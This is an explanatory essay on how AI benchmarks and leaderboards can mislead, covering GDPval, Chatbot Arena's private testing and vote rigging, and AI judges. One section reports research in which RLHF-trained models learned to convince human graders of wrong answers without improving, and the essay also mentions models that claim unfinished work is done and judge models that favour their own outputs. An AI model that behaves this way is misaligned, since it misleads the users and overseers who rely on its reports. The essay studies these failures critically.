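Better formatting may not account for all 5 points. The prompt also told the model to check its work for correctness, match each instruction to the part of the deliverable that addressed it, and avoid unnecessary words. In the same round of improvements, the researchers let the model fetch material from the web and had GPT-5 choose the best of four attempts. A test that changed only the layout of finished files would better isolate the effect of formatting. However, nearly two-thirds of the PowerPoint files still had egregious errors, so fixing the formatting completely might have raised the win rate further.

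The results by file type are harder to interpret. Claude Opus 4.1 had the highest win rate on every file type except plain text, where GPT-5 led and win rates were generally low. Patwardhan and colleagues take Claude's results on PDFs, spreadsheets and slides as a sign of better visual and aesthetic abilities.

Formatting alone may not explain why models did better on some file types than others. The researchers point out that the text tasks tend to come from different occupations, so both the work and the human opponent change with the file type. Suppose the plain-text tasks came mostly from editors and the slide decks from sales managers. A model might lose to the editors because they write for a living, and beat the sales managers because few of them are trained designers. Its win rate would then be higher on slides even if it was no better at making slides than at writing.

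Comparing two models on the same file type avoids this problem, because both do the same tasks and are compared with the same professionals' work. Claude's lead over GPT-5 on slides is therefore better evidence about the systems than the gap between Claude's results on slides and on text. But Claude ran in an app with a new feature for creating files, which may account for some of the lead.

Good formatting can still hide bad content. A spreadsheet with consistent fonts and a neat summary page looks as if someone checked the figures, so the grader may check fewer of them. GDPval's graders had far more time than Arena's voters to find errors, but the published win rates don't show how many they missed. Researchers could plant the same wrong figure in a tidy file and an untidy one, then compare how often graders catch it.

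### Training models to be convincing

Judges' weaknesses matter more when developers train models on judges' choices, as in reinforcement learning from human feedback. If judges can't distinguish a correct answer from one that only looks correct, both earn the same reward, and the second may be easier to produce.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether models learn to mislead people when nobody intends it. The researchers trained models with standard RLHF, then gave people three to ten minutes to judge whether the answers were correct. The tasks were questions about long texts (QuALITY) and programming problems (APPS). For QuALITY, the reward came from a model based on Chatbot Arena data. The researchers had the correct answers, so they could measure how often people were wrong.

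After training, the models were better at convincing people but no better at the tasks. The false positive rate, the share of wrong answers that people accepted as correct, rose by 24.1% on QuALITY and 18.3% on APPS.

Approval can rise without any gain in accuracy. Suppose a model gets 50 of 100 questions right, and people accept 45 of the right answers and 20 of the wrong ones, for an approval rate of 65%. After training, the model still gets 50 right, and people still accept 45 of those, but they now accept 30 of the wrong answers. Approval has risen to 75%, so a developer who looked only at approval would think the model had improved.

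Participants in Wen and colleagues' study worked under time pressure and judged whether answers were correct, rather than choosing between two answers. Professionals with an hour and the right reference files would probably catch more mistakes. The study also used models from 2024, and developers have changed their training since. But the basic problem can arise with any model whenever the people approving the work can't check it, and that becomes more likely as models take on harder tasks.

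According to LMArena, newer models on Chatbot Arena seemed more emotionally expressive than their predecessors by April 2025. One would expect this if developers were training on the preferences of people who like cheerful answers, but it doesn't show that the answers were wrong more often.

Adjusting a leaderboard for style wouldn't reveal the kind of change Wen and colleagues found, because a convincing wrong answer needn't be longer or have more headings than a correct one. The researchers found it by comparing people's verdicts with known answers, which open-ended work doesn't have.

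Arena has started to collect other evidence. Since June 2026, its leaderboard for agents (models that carry out multi-step tasks with tools) has used signs such as whether users download the files, express disapproval or ask for another try. In October it added an index of failures such as false attribution and claiming to have finished work that isn't done. These signs may reveal problems that a quick vote misses, but users will also download a spreadsheet with errors if they believe it is correct.

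## Can a developer climb a leaderboard without a better model?

The models in Wen and colleagues' study became more convincing without becoming more accurate. A developer can also raise a leaderboard score by testing many versions and publishing only the best result, by training on the kind of questions the leaderboard's users ask, or by entering a version it never releases to the public. Dishonest voters can change the rankings too.

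### The luckiest of ten copies

Suppose a developer enters ten copies of one model in an arena under ten anonymous names. The copies are equally good, but their scores differ by chance because each is matched with different voters, prompts and opponents. If the developer publishes the highest score and withdraws the other nine copies, a practice called selective disclosure, readers see only the luckiest result.

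The expected gain depends on the number of copies, N, and on the standard error of each score. If the errors follow a bell curve, the largest of N errors averages:

m(N) = ∫ x × N × φ(x) × Φ(x)^(N−1) dx

Here x is an error measured in standard errors, φ(x) is the height of the bell curve at x, and Φ(x) is the chance that an error falls below x. Any of the N copies could have the largest error, and the other N − 1 errors must then fall below it. The standard error of a rating is about 347 / √n points after n votes between evenly matched models, which gives these average gains:

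| Copies tested | Gain in standard errors | Gain with 1,000 votes each | Gain with 3,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 6 points | 4 points |
| 10 | 1.54 | 17 points | 10 points |
| 27 | 2.00 | 22 points | 13 points |
| 50 | 2.25 | 25 points | 14 points |

Even 13 points is nearly twice the lead that Gemini 4 Carbon had on Arena's text leaderboard in late November 2026.

The gain fades if the chosen copy stays on the site, because the developer chose it before the new votes came in. A copy chosen from 27 after 3,000 votes each would start about 13 points too high, but another 9,000 votes would reduce the excess to about 3 points.

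### When the versions really differ

Developers usually test versions that differ, for example because they trained each one on a slightly different mix of data. If the versions' true strengths have a standard deviation of σ_v and each score has a standard error of σ_e, the best of N versions will on average score this far above the average version:

m(N) × √(σ_v² + σ_e²)

When a developer tests several versions of a model and picks the one with the highest score, part of that version's lead over the average is real and the rest is luck. The real share is σ_v² / (σ_v² + σ_e²), where σ_v is the standard deviation of the versions' true scores and σ_e is the standard error of each measured score. With 27 versions, 3,000 votes each and a σ_v of 20 points, the winner's score would be about 42 points above average, of which about 38 would be real and 4 would be luck.

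This distinction explains much of a dispute over *The Leaderboard Illusion*, a study of Chatbot Arena by Shivalika Singh and colleagues at the AI company Cohere and several research institutions. In their simulation, testing 20 versions raised the best score by about 50 points, although a summary box in the paper still gives about 100 points for ten versions. A 50-point gain requires the versions' scores to have a standard deviation of about 27. Luck alone would produce that spread only if each version had about 170 votes, far fewer than Arena collects.

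*Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note defending Arena, objects that the simulation mixes luck with real differences and that its result depends entirely on the variance the researchers chose. That criticism seems right. The note adds that one purpose of a benchmark is to help developers find their best model.

But the best version on an arena is the one its voters like most. If the 27 versions differed mainly in how cheerful they sounded, the winner could have a real lead of 38 points without being more accurate. It could also overtake a slightly better model whose developer had entered only one version.

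### An audit of Chatbot Arena

To find out how developers used the site, Singh and colleagues combined records of 2 million battles, covering 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025. Arena's public data left out unreleased models, so the researchers also collected about 5,800 battles from the site and asked each anonymous model who had made it. Models sometimes answer wrongly, so the counts are approximate.

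The researchers found 27 private versions from Meta in the run-up to its Llama 4 release, ten from Google, and none from academic labs. Meta had another 16 on the vision leaderboard. In one week of November 2024, a Google model took first place, an OpenAI model replaced it six days later, and another Google model regained the lead the next day. The researchers think Google must have been testing several versions at once, since a new model takes much longer than a week to develop.

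The researchers then tried private testing themselves. They entered two identical copies of Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B, which scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models ranked between them. The gap is about 1.1 standard errors, so chance easily explains it. They also entered two different versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B, which scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models ranked between them. That gap is about 2.2 standard errors, so it probably reflects some real difference.

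Arena objected that the identical copies' confidence intervals overlapped, so there was no evidence that they would rank differently. This is true, but a developer who can hide the lower score still gains four places by luck.

The audit also found large differences in how much data each company received. OpenAI's models accounted for an estimated 20.4% of the data and Google's for 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download, shared 29.7%, and 41 fully open-source models shared 8.9%. On their busiest days, individual models from Google and OpenAI appeared in up to 34% of battles, compared with at most 3.3% for the startup Reka. More battles make a model's score more precise and give a company that hosts its own model more of the prompts that users type.

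The researchers also found that Arena had, without announcing it, almost stopped including 205 of the 243 models in battles, although its code listed only 47 as retired. Removal affected 88% of open-weight models, 89% of open-source models and 80% of proprietary ones.

Removing models can distort a ranking if users' questions change. The share of prompts in languages other than English rose from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025, and a multilingual model that was removed early would get no credit for handling the later ones. In a simulation with four models, removing one halfway through changed the whole ranking. But the researchers gave the models extreme strengths and weaknesses, with one beating another 90% of the time on one type of task and 20% on the other, so the simulation doesn't show how inaccurate Arena's ranking was.

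### Arena's reply

Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which enters its own models on the leaderboard, and Arena had its own reputation to defend. The researchers disclose their ties to Cohere and say they began the study after noticing that the company's Aya Expanse appeared less often than proprietary models.

Arena replied that open models had 40.9% of battles, and that the paper's figure of 8.8% left out open-weight models such as Llama. The paper now reports the two groups separately, and their shares add up to 38.6%. The two sides therefore nearly agree on the total, but they disagree about whether battles are divided fairly. Arena says it shows the best models more often to give users a better experience, and that the biggest labs often have several of the best models.

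Arena also denied favouring large companies. It said that any provider could test as many versions as Arena had room for, and that large labs submitted more because they developed more. Arena had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since January 2025, including vision models. It said this was two to three times as many as it had tested for xAI or OpenAI.

The researchers had called private testing an unstated policy, but Arena said its rules for unreleased models had been public since March 2024. But it also promised that a future version would explicitly allow all providers to test multiple versions, which suggests that the existing rules hadn't made this clear. Small labs may therefore have missed the chance because they didn't know they were allowed to do it.

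Arena estimated that testing 50 versions with 3,000 votes each would add about 11 points, close to the 14 in the table above. It said this gain would shrink towards zero as new votes arrived, and that any larger gain had to come from a substantially better model. The Llama 4 release a few weeks earlier is a reason to doubt that last claim.

### The Llama 4 that nobody could download

Meta released Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025. The launch announcement, which the software developer Simon Willison quotes on his blog, credited an "experimental chat version" with 1,417 points on the arena. People who downloaded Maverick got a different version.

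LMArena, as the organisation was then called, published more than 2,000 of the ranked version's battles. In a statement that Willison also quotes, it said Meta should have made clearer that the ranked version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". According to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025), its answers in these battles were consistently longer and more heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons.

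LMArena then tested the downloadable version. It ranked below GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, most of which had been out for some time, according to Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*. A user's post quoted in that article put it 32nd. The conference version of *The Leaderboard Illusion* says one provider tested 27 private versions before making public a model that ranked second.

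Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later told the *Financial Times* that the results "were fudged a little bit". He said the team had used different models for different benchmarks, according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*. If a company does that, each published score can be accurate even if no single model achieves them all.

### What Arena changed

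Arena has since tightened several of its rules. It has kept a public list of retired models since June 2025, according to LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy*. Its current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, requires a developer that wants a score before a model's public release to confirm in writing that the tested and released models are identical. If they turn out to differ, Arena removes the model until it can retest it.

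In September 2025, Arena also began marking a model's score as preliminary if the model was tested anonymously before its release. The label stays until the model has enough votes from after the release. Arena originally planned to require 2,000, but its current policy doesn't specify a number.

This removes most of the luck in selective disclosure. A developer can still gain by choosing the version that best suits voters' tastes, because voters will favor the same qualities in new battles. Singh and colleagues had recommended that Arena publish every tested version's score and set a public limit on private versions, such as three at a time. Arena adopted neither proposal. Developers may still test multiple versions, see the results privately and withdraw unreleased models. The policy reserves only 20% of battles for pairs of public models, so up to 80% could include an unreleased one.

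Arena also still adjusts how often models appear. The April 2026 version of its policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, gives the example of showing new and leading models more often. Arena says its weighting keeps this from biasing the scores. Even if the weighting works, companies whose models appear in more battles receive more data.

### Training on the arena's questions

That data is useful partly because prompts recur. In Cohere's records, 7.3% of the prompts from December 2024 appeared again word for word in January 2025. Counting prompts with very similar meanings raised the figure to 9%.

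Singh and colleagues tested how much a developer could gain from such data. They took a base model with 7 billion parameters and trained three versions for the same number of steps. One used no Arena data, one used 30% and one used 70%, with the rest coming from Cohere's own collection of instructions, mathematics, code and multilingual examples. They then had GPT-4o compare each version's answers with those of Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts taken from Arena. They also gave each version MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge:

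| Share of Arena data in training | Win rate on ArenaHard | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, a relative gain of 112%. On the rating scale, that is equivalent to about 200 points.

Arena objected that this was not a 112% gain on Arena itself, because an AI model judged the answers instead of people. The researchers had chosen ArenaHard because its rankings have a 98.6% correlation with Arena's. But that correlation comes from models trained in many different ways, and it may not hold for a model trained specifically on Arena data. Such a model could learn habits that GPT-4o rates more highly than people do.

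The MMLU scores didn't improve, but this is weaker evidence that the gains were specific to Arena than the researchers suggest. A multiple-choice test can't measure how well a model writes an explanation or follows a complicated request, and training on real users' questions might improve both. To test this, the researchers would have needed open-ended prompts from outside Arena and graders who checked the answers for accuracy.

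Still, the experiment shows that a model can improve a lot on one test without improving on another. The researchers trained each version only once and didn't try to find the best settings, so a company with far more Arena data could probably gain more.

### Dishonest votes

The methods so far rely on honest voters. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) estimates how many dishonest votes it would take to change the ranking if a voter could tell which model wrote an answer. In an offline copy of Chatbot Arena with about 1.7 million real votes, moving the second-placed model to first took 696 dishonest votes, and moving the fifth-placed model to first took 3,127. Low-ranked models were easier to move because they had fewer votes. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2025) also reports simulations,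 in which only hundreds of votes were needed to improve models' ranks.

Other estimates are much lower. Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026), in *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, changed the leader in a set of 57,477 Arena votes by adding nine votes or reversing three. That set was far smaller, its top two models were almost level, and the researchers could choose which models met. Across the datasets they studied, moving the lower model far enough ahead that the two confidence intervals no longer overlapped took about 13 times as many changes on average as just moving it ahead.

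A real attacker can't choose which models appear. In the larger simulation, the target model appeared so seldom that casting those 696 votes required about 45,000 prompts. Limiting each account's activity is therefore a useful defence. Requiring a login makes extra accounts harder to create, and tests that block automated programs make each vote harder to cast. A site can also look for users whose choices differ from what the ratings predict, although this works less well if attackers otherwise vote like everyone else.

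The researchers helped Arena strengthen these defences but concluded that no defence would stop an attacker with enough money to hire many real people. Arena told them at the time that it knew of no attempts to manipulate its leaderboard. In January 2026, Arena began applying its vote filters more consistently, which changed the rankings only slightly.

Replacing voters with a judge model eliminates fake accounts, but Huang and colleagues cite research showing that judge models are also easy to game. A developer with access to the same judge can practise on it privately. Keeping the judge's identity secret makes this harder, and having people recheck some of its verdicts may reveal answers that appeal only to the judge.

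### Public and private tasks

GDPval's graders are recruited professionals, so fake accounts are not much of a concern. Its 220 public tasks are easier to exploit, because any developer can study them, test models on them and pay experts to criticise the results. The tasks might also end up in web data used to train later models.

Suppose a model would normally win half of its comparisons, but its developer has tuned it to win every comparison on 22 of the 220 tasks. Its overall win rate rises from 50% to 55%, even though it is no better at anything else. Readers can't tell from the published scores whether any company has done this.

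Less obvious tuning is harder to judge. OpenAI's formatting prompt includes an instruction to look for cut-off text, which would help with almost any slide deck, whereas an instruction to put the front of the stage at the bottom of the page would help with only one task. Between these extremes, a developer could keep adjusting the prompt and software until the 220 tasks went well, without knowing how much of the improvement would carry over to other work.

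Selective disclosure can also inflate win rates on GDPval. The overall win rates have a standard error of 1.1 to 3.4 points, so if a developer tested ten equally good versions and published only the best result, that result could be about 2 to 5 points too high. The real gain would probably be smaller, because all ten versions would do the same tasks and be compared with the same professionals' work.

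Private tasks prevent developers from memorising answers or adjusting a prompt for a particular brief. They can also be used to check public scores. If a model wins 60% of comparisons on the public tasks but only 50% on equally difficult private ones, tuning to the public tasks is a likely reason.

Keeping tasks private doesn't help if the organisation that holds them also makes one of the competing models, as OpenAI does. Other companies may see the tasks too, because testing a model through its developer's app sends the prompts to that developer. Even with private tasks, a developer can have ten versions tested and report only the best.

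A developer can also train on similar tasks without seeing the private ones. If the private set contains more stage plots, training on a thousand other stage plots will help. Keeping the tasks private also prevents outsiders from checking them for mistakes like the odd position of the drums in the public stage-plot brief.

In a stronger test, an independent organisation would write new tasks after each developer had committed to a final model, then publish every result. Writing and reviewing tasks to GDPval's standard is expensive, so most organisations could afford only a small set, and the margins of error would be wide.

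## Can AI judges stand in for experts?

Grading the work adds to the expense of writing new tasks. An expert's first review of a GDPval task took 109 minutes on average. Patwardhan and colleagues estimate that this cost $86 based on median US wages, about a quarter of the $361 it would cost to have a professional do the task. The actual cost was probably higher, since experienced experts earn more than the median.

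At an hour each, the 1,980 comparisons for one model would take about a year of full-time work and cost roughly $94,000 at the same wages. OpenAI therefore trained a judge model, based on GPT-5, to compare deliverables the way its experts do, and made it available to other researchers. The model is faster and cheaper than the experts, but OpenAI still recommends using people.

### What does 66% agreement mean?

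To measure inter-rater agreement, Patwardhan and colleagues turned each verdict into a number: 1 if the grader preferred the model's work, 0.5 for a tie, and 0 if the grader preferred the professional's. The agreement between two verdicts H and A on the same deliverable is:

agreement = 1 − |H − A|

Two graders score 1 if they reach the same verdict, 0.5 if only one calls a tie, and 0 if they pick opposite sides. The average score over many deliverables was 70.8% for two experts and 65.7% for an expert and the automated grader. The paper describes the grader as only 5% below the experts.

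Graders who never looked at the work would also agree much of the time. Two people flipping coins would score 50%, and two choosing at random among the three verdicts would score 56% because of the half credit for ties.

Chance agreement is higher still when one side usually wins. If two graders each favour the model in a share w of comparisons, choose at random and never call ties, they agree with probability 1 − 2w(1 − w). The table applies this to the five models whose overall results have appeared above, counting ties as wins for the model. The last column shows how often a grader who always chose the professional would agree with an expert:

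| Model | Wins or ties | Agreement by chance | Agreement if always choosing the professional |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 78% | 88% |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 59% | 71% |
| o3 | 35.2% | 54% | 65% |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 52% | 61% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 47.6% | 50% | 52% |
| Average | 32.7% | 59% | 67% |

So a grader that always chose the professional's work, without opening a file, would have agreed with the experts about 67% of the time. That is slightly more often than OpenAI's grader did, though the two averages may not cover the same mix of models. Such a grader would be useless because it would give every model a win rate of zero, so raw agreement alone is weak evidence that a grader is good. The experts' tendency to prefer the professional's work also helps explain why agreement was highest for the weakest models.

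If chance agreement is 59%, two experts do 12 points better than chance and the automated grader does 7 points better. The five-point gap is about two-fifths of the experts' advantage over chance. If chance agreement were 50%, the gap would be about a quarter of that advantage. Statistics such as Cohen's kappa correct for chance, but the researchers say these are less suitable because GDPval's verdicts have an order, with a tie in the middle. They could have reported a weighted kappa, which can account for that order.

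Another rough way to judge the gap is to ask how often each grader would match a consensus of experts. Suppose that there are no ties and that each expert independently gives the consensus verdict with probability p. Two experts then agree if both match the consensus or both miss it:

p² + (1 − p)² = 0.708, so p = 0.82

By the same reasoning, the automated grader would match the consensus on 74% of comparisons, compared with 82% for a single expert. Combining judgments would widen the gap. On these assumptions, a majority of three experts would match the consensus 92% of the time, while asking the same judge model three times would help less because it would tend to repeat its mistakes.

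The experts are also far from a perfect standard. In the review of GPT-5's losses, reviewers preferred the model's work in about 23% of their ratings. Some of these disagreements must be mistakes, but two experienced people can also want different things from a sales presentation. A judge model trained to imitate one group of experts will learn that group's tastes as well as its knowledge.

### Where OpenAI's grader struggled

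The automated grader agreed less with experts when it judged OpenAI's own stronger models. It came closest to the experts' level of agreement with each other when it judged other companies' models. Some drop is expected because close contests are harder to judge, but that alone doesn't explain the difference between companies. Patwardhan and colleagues link this to an earlier finding by Panickssery and colleagues that language models recognise and favour their own writing.

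That is plausible, since the grader is built on GPT-5, but lower agreement could also mean the grader was too harsh on OpenAI's models. The direct test is whether it chose their work more often than the experts did on the same pairs.

OpenAI marked 12 of the 220 public tasks as ungradable. Some, such as a task to find music online, require internet access, which the grader lacks. Three are software tasks that need programming languages other than Python. The grader also handles sounds other than speech poorly, and missing fonts can change how a professional's document looks. The agreement figures exclude these 12 tasks, so the 65.7% covers only the work the grader was best able to judge.

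### GDPval-AA: models judging models

Artificial Analysis runs a version of the test, called GDPval-AA, without expert graders. Its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes how version 2.1 works.

Each model attempts the 220 public tasks once. It works as an agent in a sandbox, an isolated computer with the task's reference files on it. The agent can run commands, search the web and read pages, and models that accept images can also inspect their own slides and charts. The agent has up to 250 turns, each with one message and any tools it uses. It can submit its files or give up at any point.

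A judge model then compares two models' submissions for the same task. Each comparison has one judge from a panel of GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5. Gemini judges all tasks with audio or video. The judge receives the task, the reference files and both submissions, labelled A and B at random. Software converts documents to text and images so that the judge can check wording and layout.

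Artificial Analysis first spreads each model's comparisons evenly over tasks, judges and opponents to get rough ratings. It then concentrates on pairs with similar ratings, while still balancing the tasks. Finally, it fits all the ratings together and fixes DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 1,600 points.

In late 2026, the leading models were very close. These are their best results as listed by Artificial Analysis, with the gaps converted into winning chances:

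| Model | Company | Rating | Chance that Claude Opus 5.5 wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 1,866 ± 26 | – |
| Muse Wonder Full | Meta | 1,857 ± 25 | 51.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot | 1,856 ± 27 | 51.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Anthropic | 1,838 ± 23 | 54.0% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 1,830 ± 27 | 55.2% |
| Qwen4 Max | Alibaba | 1,809 ± 24 | 58.1% |

The combined margin of error for two of these ratings is 35 to 38 points, so Claude Opus 5.5 is not clearly ahead of any of the next four.

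Claude's 1,866 points also imply that it would beat DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 82% of the time, but they don't give its chance of beating a professional.

### When human work scored 1,000

The previous version, launched in June 2026, did have a human reference point, which Artificial Analysis (2026) set at 1,000 points. Claude Fable 5 scored 1,818, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 1,638 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,531. Even DeepSeek V4 Flash, a much cheaper model, scored 1,189, and Artificial Analysis (2026) put the model's July update at 1,559.

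Taken literally, GPT-5.5's lead of 531 points means it would beat a professional 96% of the time, but OpenAI reported 84.9%, even with ties counted as wins. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, OpenAI's figure was the higher one. The preview version scored 962, slightly below the human level, which implies a 45% win rate with ties counted as half a win. OpenAI reported that Gemini won or tied 67.3% of its comparisons. About 45% of those comparisons would have to be ties for both figures to be right.

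Different test conditions may explain some of this, but even with a human anchor, GDPval-AA's ratings weren't interchangeable with win rates over professionals.

The ratings also drifted. By the time OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 in July, Claude Fable 5 had fallen from 1,818 to 1,760 and GPT-5.5 from 1,531 to 1,494. On 4 September, Artificial Analysis (2026) said it had improved its sampling and re-anchored the scale to make ratings more stable as new models arrived. Version 2.1 followed later that month, with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash as the anchor.

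The changelog doesn't explain the choice of DeepSeek, but part of the problem with the human anchor was probably that it sat so far below the leading models. A competitor 818 points behind wins only about one comparison in 110, and each comparison gives about a 28th as much information as one between equals. Measuring the gap well therefore takes many comparisons, and any error in it moves all the leading models up or down together. An anchor closer to the leaders avoids this, but the scale no longer shows where human work falls.

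### Self-preference and position bias

A panel of AI judges reduces the effect of self-preference, a judge model's tendency to favour its own work or that of related models. Suppose two models are equally good, but a judge from the same family as one of them picks that model 65% of the time. If that judge decided every comparison, the related model would gain a false lead of 108 rating points. If two neutral judges decided two-thirds of the comparisons, the related model would win 55% overall and its false lead would fall to 35 points.

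That is a large improvement, but 35 points is also nearly the entire gap between first and fifth place on GDPval-AA. The panel has judges from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, but none from Meta or Moonshot. If self-preference of this size exists, it could easily put Claude Opus 5.5 ahead of Muse Wonder Full and Kimi K3.1 Pro. Having a judge from the same company clearly isn't enough by itself to rank a model highly, because no OpenAI or Google model is in the top ten. Artificial Analysis could check for self-preference by refitting the ratings without the Claude judge's verdicts on Claude's work. Gemini is the only judge on tasks with audio or video, so the panel offers no protection against self-preference there.

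The direct evidence from 2026 is mildly reassuring. Artificial Analysis checked another of its panels, which grades legal work, and found that each judge had minimal bias towards models from its own family. It still averages the three judges' grades. But those judges checked documents against specific criteria, which probably leaves less room for favouritism than an open question about which of two documents is better.

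Position bias is easier to deal with. Suppose a judge picks the better submission 80% of the time when it comes first and 60% when it comes second. With random labelling, the judge picks it 70% of the time on average, so neither model gains an unfair advantage across many comparisons. The bias still adds noise, and the order may have decided any single verdict. Position switching, as in Xu and colleagues' 2025 experiments, would reveal which verdicts depend on the order, but it would at least double the cost.

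### Allowing for unreliable judges

Since version 2.1, GDPval-AA has used Crowd-BT, a form of the Bradley–Terry model for judges who sometimes make mistakes. It adds a number η (eta) for the quality of the judge:

P(judge picks i) = η × p + (1 − η) × (1 − p)

Here p is the ordinary Bradley–Terry probability that i beats j. A judge with η = 1 follows these probabilities exactly, and a judge with η = 0.5 picks either option with equal probability.

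Suppose judges with an η of 0.9 pick model A over model B 74% of the time. An ordinary fit puts A 182 points ahead. Crowd-BT treats some of B's wins as mistakes, estimates p at 80%, and puts A 241 points ahead. Artificial Analysis estimated η from past judgments and reports that the ratings changed but the models' order largely stayed the same.

Crowd-BT also limits how much one strange verdict can change a score. In an ordinary fit, a loss to an opponent 800 points weaker should happen about 1% of the time, so it lowers the score sharply. With an η of 0.9, such losses should happen about 11% of the time, so one more has little effect. A Crowd-BT fit should therefore be less fragile than the one in which Huang and colleagues changed the leader by deleting two votes.

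However, the formula treats a judge's mistakes as random, so it can't correct for a judge that always errs in the same direction. It also uses no known correct answers. Suppose all three judges prefer a well-formatted spreadsheet with a wrong total to a plain one with the right total. Their verdicts will be consistent with each other and η will be high, but the spreadsheet with the wrong total will still win.

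Panels don't remove such shared blind spots either. Judges from different companies may have learned similar preferences from similar training data, and on GDPval-AA they all receive the same converted files. If the conversion loses a comment or an animation, every judge will miss it, whereas a person opening the original might notice it.

The best check would be to have experts regrade a random sample of the same comparisons. Artificial Analysis could then report how often they agree with the AI judges for each model family, corrected for chance. Its methodology includes no such figure for GDPval-AA. Without one, the ratings are good evidence that these judges pick a model's work more often when it is 300 points ahead, but weak evidence about which of the top five models a professional would choose.

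### When one false statement costs everything

Judge models can also grade with a rubric, which gives them a narrower question. Artificial Analysis does this in Harvey LAB-AA, a test of legal work that it built with Harvey, a company that makes AI tools for lawyers. The test has 120 private tasks in 24 areas of law. An agent reads the case documents and writes, for example, a memo or a deposition summary. Three judges (GPT-6 Sol, Grok 4.7 and Claude Opus 5.5) each decide whether the work meets every criterion in a rubric of 44 to 90 items.

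The headline score for each task is the share of the three judges who find that the work meets every criterion, so the task scores two-thirds if two of them do. A judge who finds even one criterion unmet gives the work no credit. A model with a 98% chance of meeting each criterion, independently of the rest, would meet all 55 in a typical rubric only 33% of the time. Artificial Analysis therefore also reports how often work misses at most one or two criteria.

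Since version 1.1, a single material hallucination has reduced the task's score to zero, however well the document did on the rubric. Here a hallucination means a statement that contradicts the case documents, cites something they don't contain, or makes a specific claim about the case with no basis in them. Artificial Analysis added the rule after Harvey's studies found that hallucinations were a main reason human experts preferred one of two otherwise comprehensive answers.

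One judge flags statements that may be false and quotes the evidence. A second, more sceptical judge then checks each flag against the documents and upholds or dismisses it. A careful supervisor does similar checks, but a grader choosing between two polished memos may skip them.

However, the check doesn't cover citations to case law or statutes, so a memo could invent a court decision without triggering the zero, unless grading against the rubric happened to catch it. The check also relies on a single model, GPT-6 Sol, rather than the panel.

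### Combining rubrics with comparisons

AA-Briefcase, a test built around long business projects, uses both a rubric and pairwise comparisons. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Briefcase v1.1* describes a rubric that covers whether the work follows the instructions and reaches the right conclusions. Judges also compare two submissions and choose separately which has the stronger analysis and which looks more professional, so a judge can prefer one report's reasoning and the other's layout.

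One rubric item in Artificial Analysis' *AA Briefcase Lite*, a public sample, requires a market overview to rank the company Aurora Eggs second, reflect that it is privately owned, and use the refined market share from Friday instead of an earlier figure. Without this criterion to check against, a judge comparing two attractive overviews could easily miss the outdated number.

The rubric judges don't see the source files, though. They are instructed to check that citations are present, specific and well formed, without confirming what the sources contain. They can therefore miss a false claim with a convincing citation if no criterion covers it. Harvey LAB-AA's hallucination check is designed to catch such claims.

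Artificial Analysis turns the rubric scores into synthetic head-to-head matches and merges them with the two sets of comparisons in one rating. This makes models easier to rank, but strong presentation can then offset failed criteria, unlike in Harvey LAB-AA, where nothing can offset a material hallucination.

The two business tests also produce different gaps between the same models. Kimi K3.1 Pro is 10 points behind Claude Opus 5.5 on GDPval-AA but 124 behind on AA-Briefcase, while Muse Wonder Full is 9 points behind on the first and 67 on the second. AA-Briefcase has private tasks, longer projects and rubric checks, and any of these could be the reason. If the rubric checks caused the wider gap, Kimi's work would be nearly as persuasive as Claude's but less often correct. If the private tasks caused it, Kimi's developers may have tuned the model for tasks like GDPval's. The combined ratings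 can't show which explanation is right, but the separate scores for rubric, analysis and presentation would at least show where Kimi falls behind.

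## What does a win rate say about the quality and usefulness of the work?

A GDPval score above 50% doesn't establish that a model is as good as a professional, because the headline rate counts ties as wins and each comparison is against one person's attempt. People often read 50% as the point where a model matches a professional. The title of Axios' *Bots are elbowing out humans in skill at office work* (2025) suggested that models were already passing that point when GDPval launched, although the best one was still losing 52% of its comparisons.

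### What would an equally good professional score?

If a second professional, exactly as good as the first, did every GDPval task, the second's wins and losses would balance, and their wins-or-ties rate would be 50% plus half the share of ties. With the 21.1% share of ties that GPT-5.2 Thinking had, that rate would be 60.6%. GPT-5.2 Thinking scored 70.9%, so it was ahead of the professionals by this standard too. GPT-5 had far fewer ties, and at its share an equally good professional would score 51.7%.

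The wins-or-ties rate alone is sometimes enough to show who is ahead. GPT-5.4 won or tied 83.0% of its comparisons and lost 17.0%. It would be behind the professionals only if it won less than 17.0%, which would require ties in more than 66% of comparisons.

However, a second professional given the same task would probably lose to the first more often than they won. The first professional wrote the task and knew exactly what they had in mind, while the second would have only the written brief, as the model does. A model could therefore lose slightly more often than it wins and still match a typical member of the occupation. OpenAI could measure this disadvantage by having a second professional do each task and entering that work in the same blind comparisons.

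Win rates also ignore margins, so two models can both score 50% even if one loses narrowly and the other disastrously.

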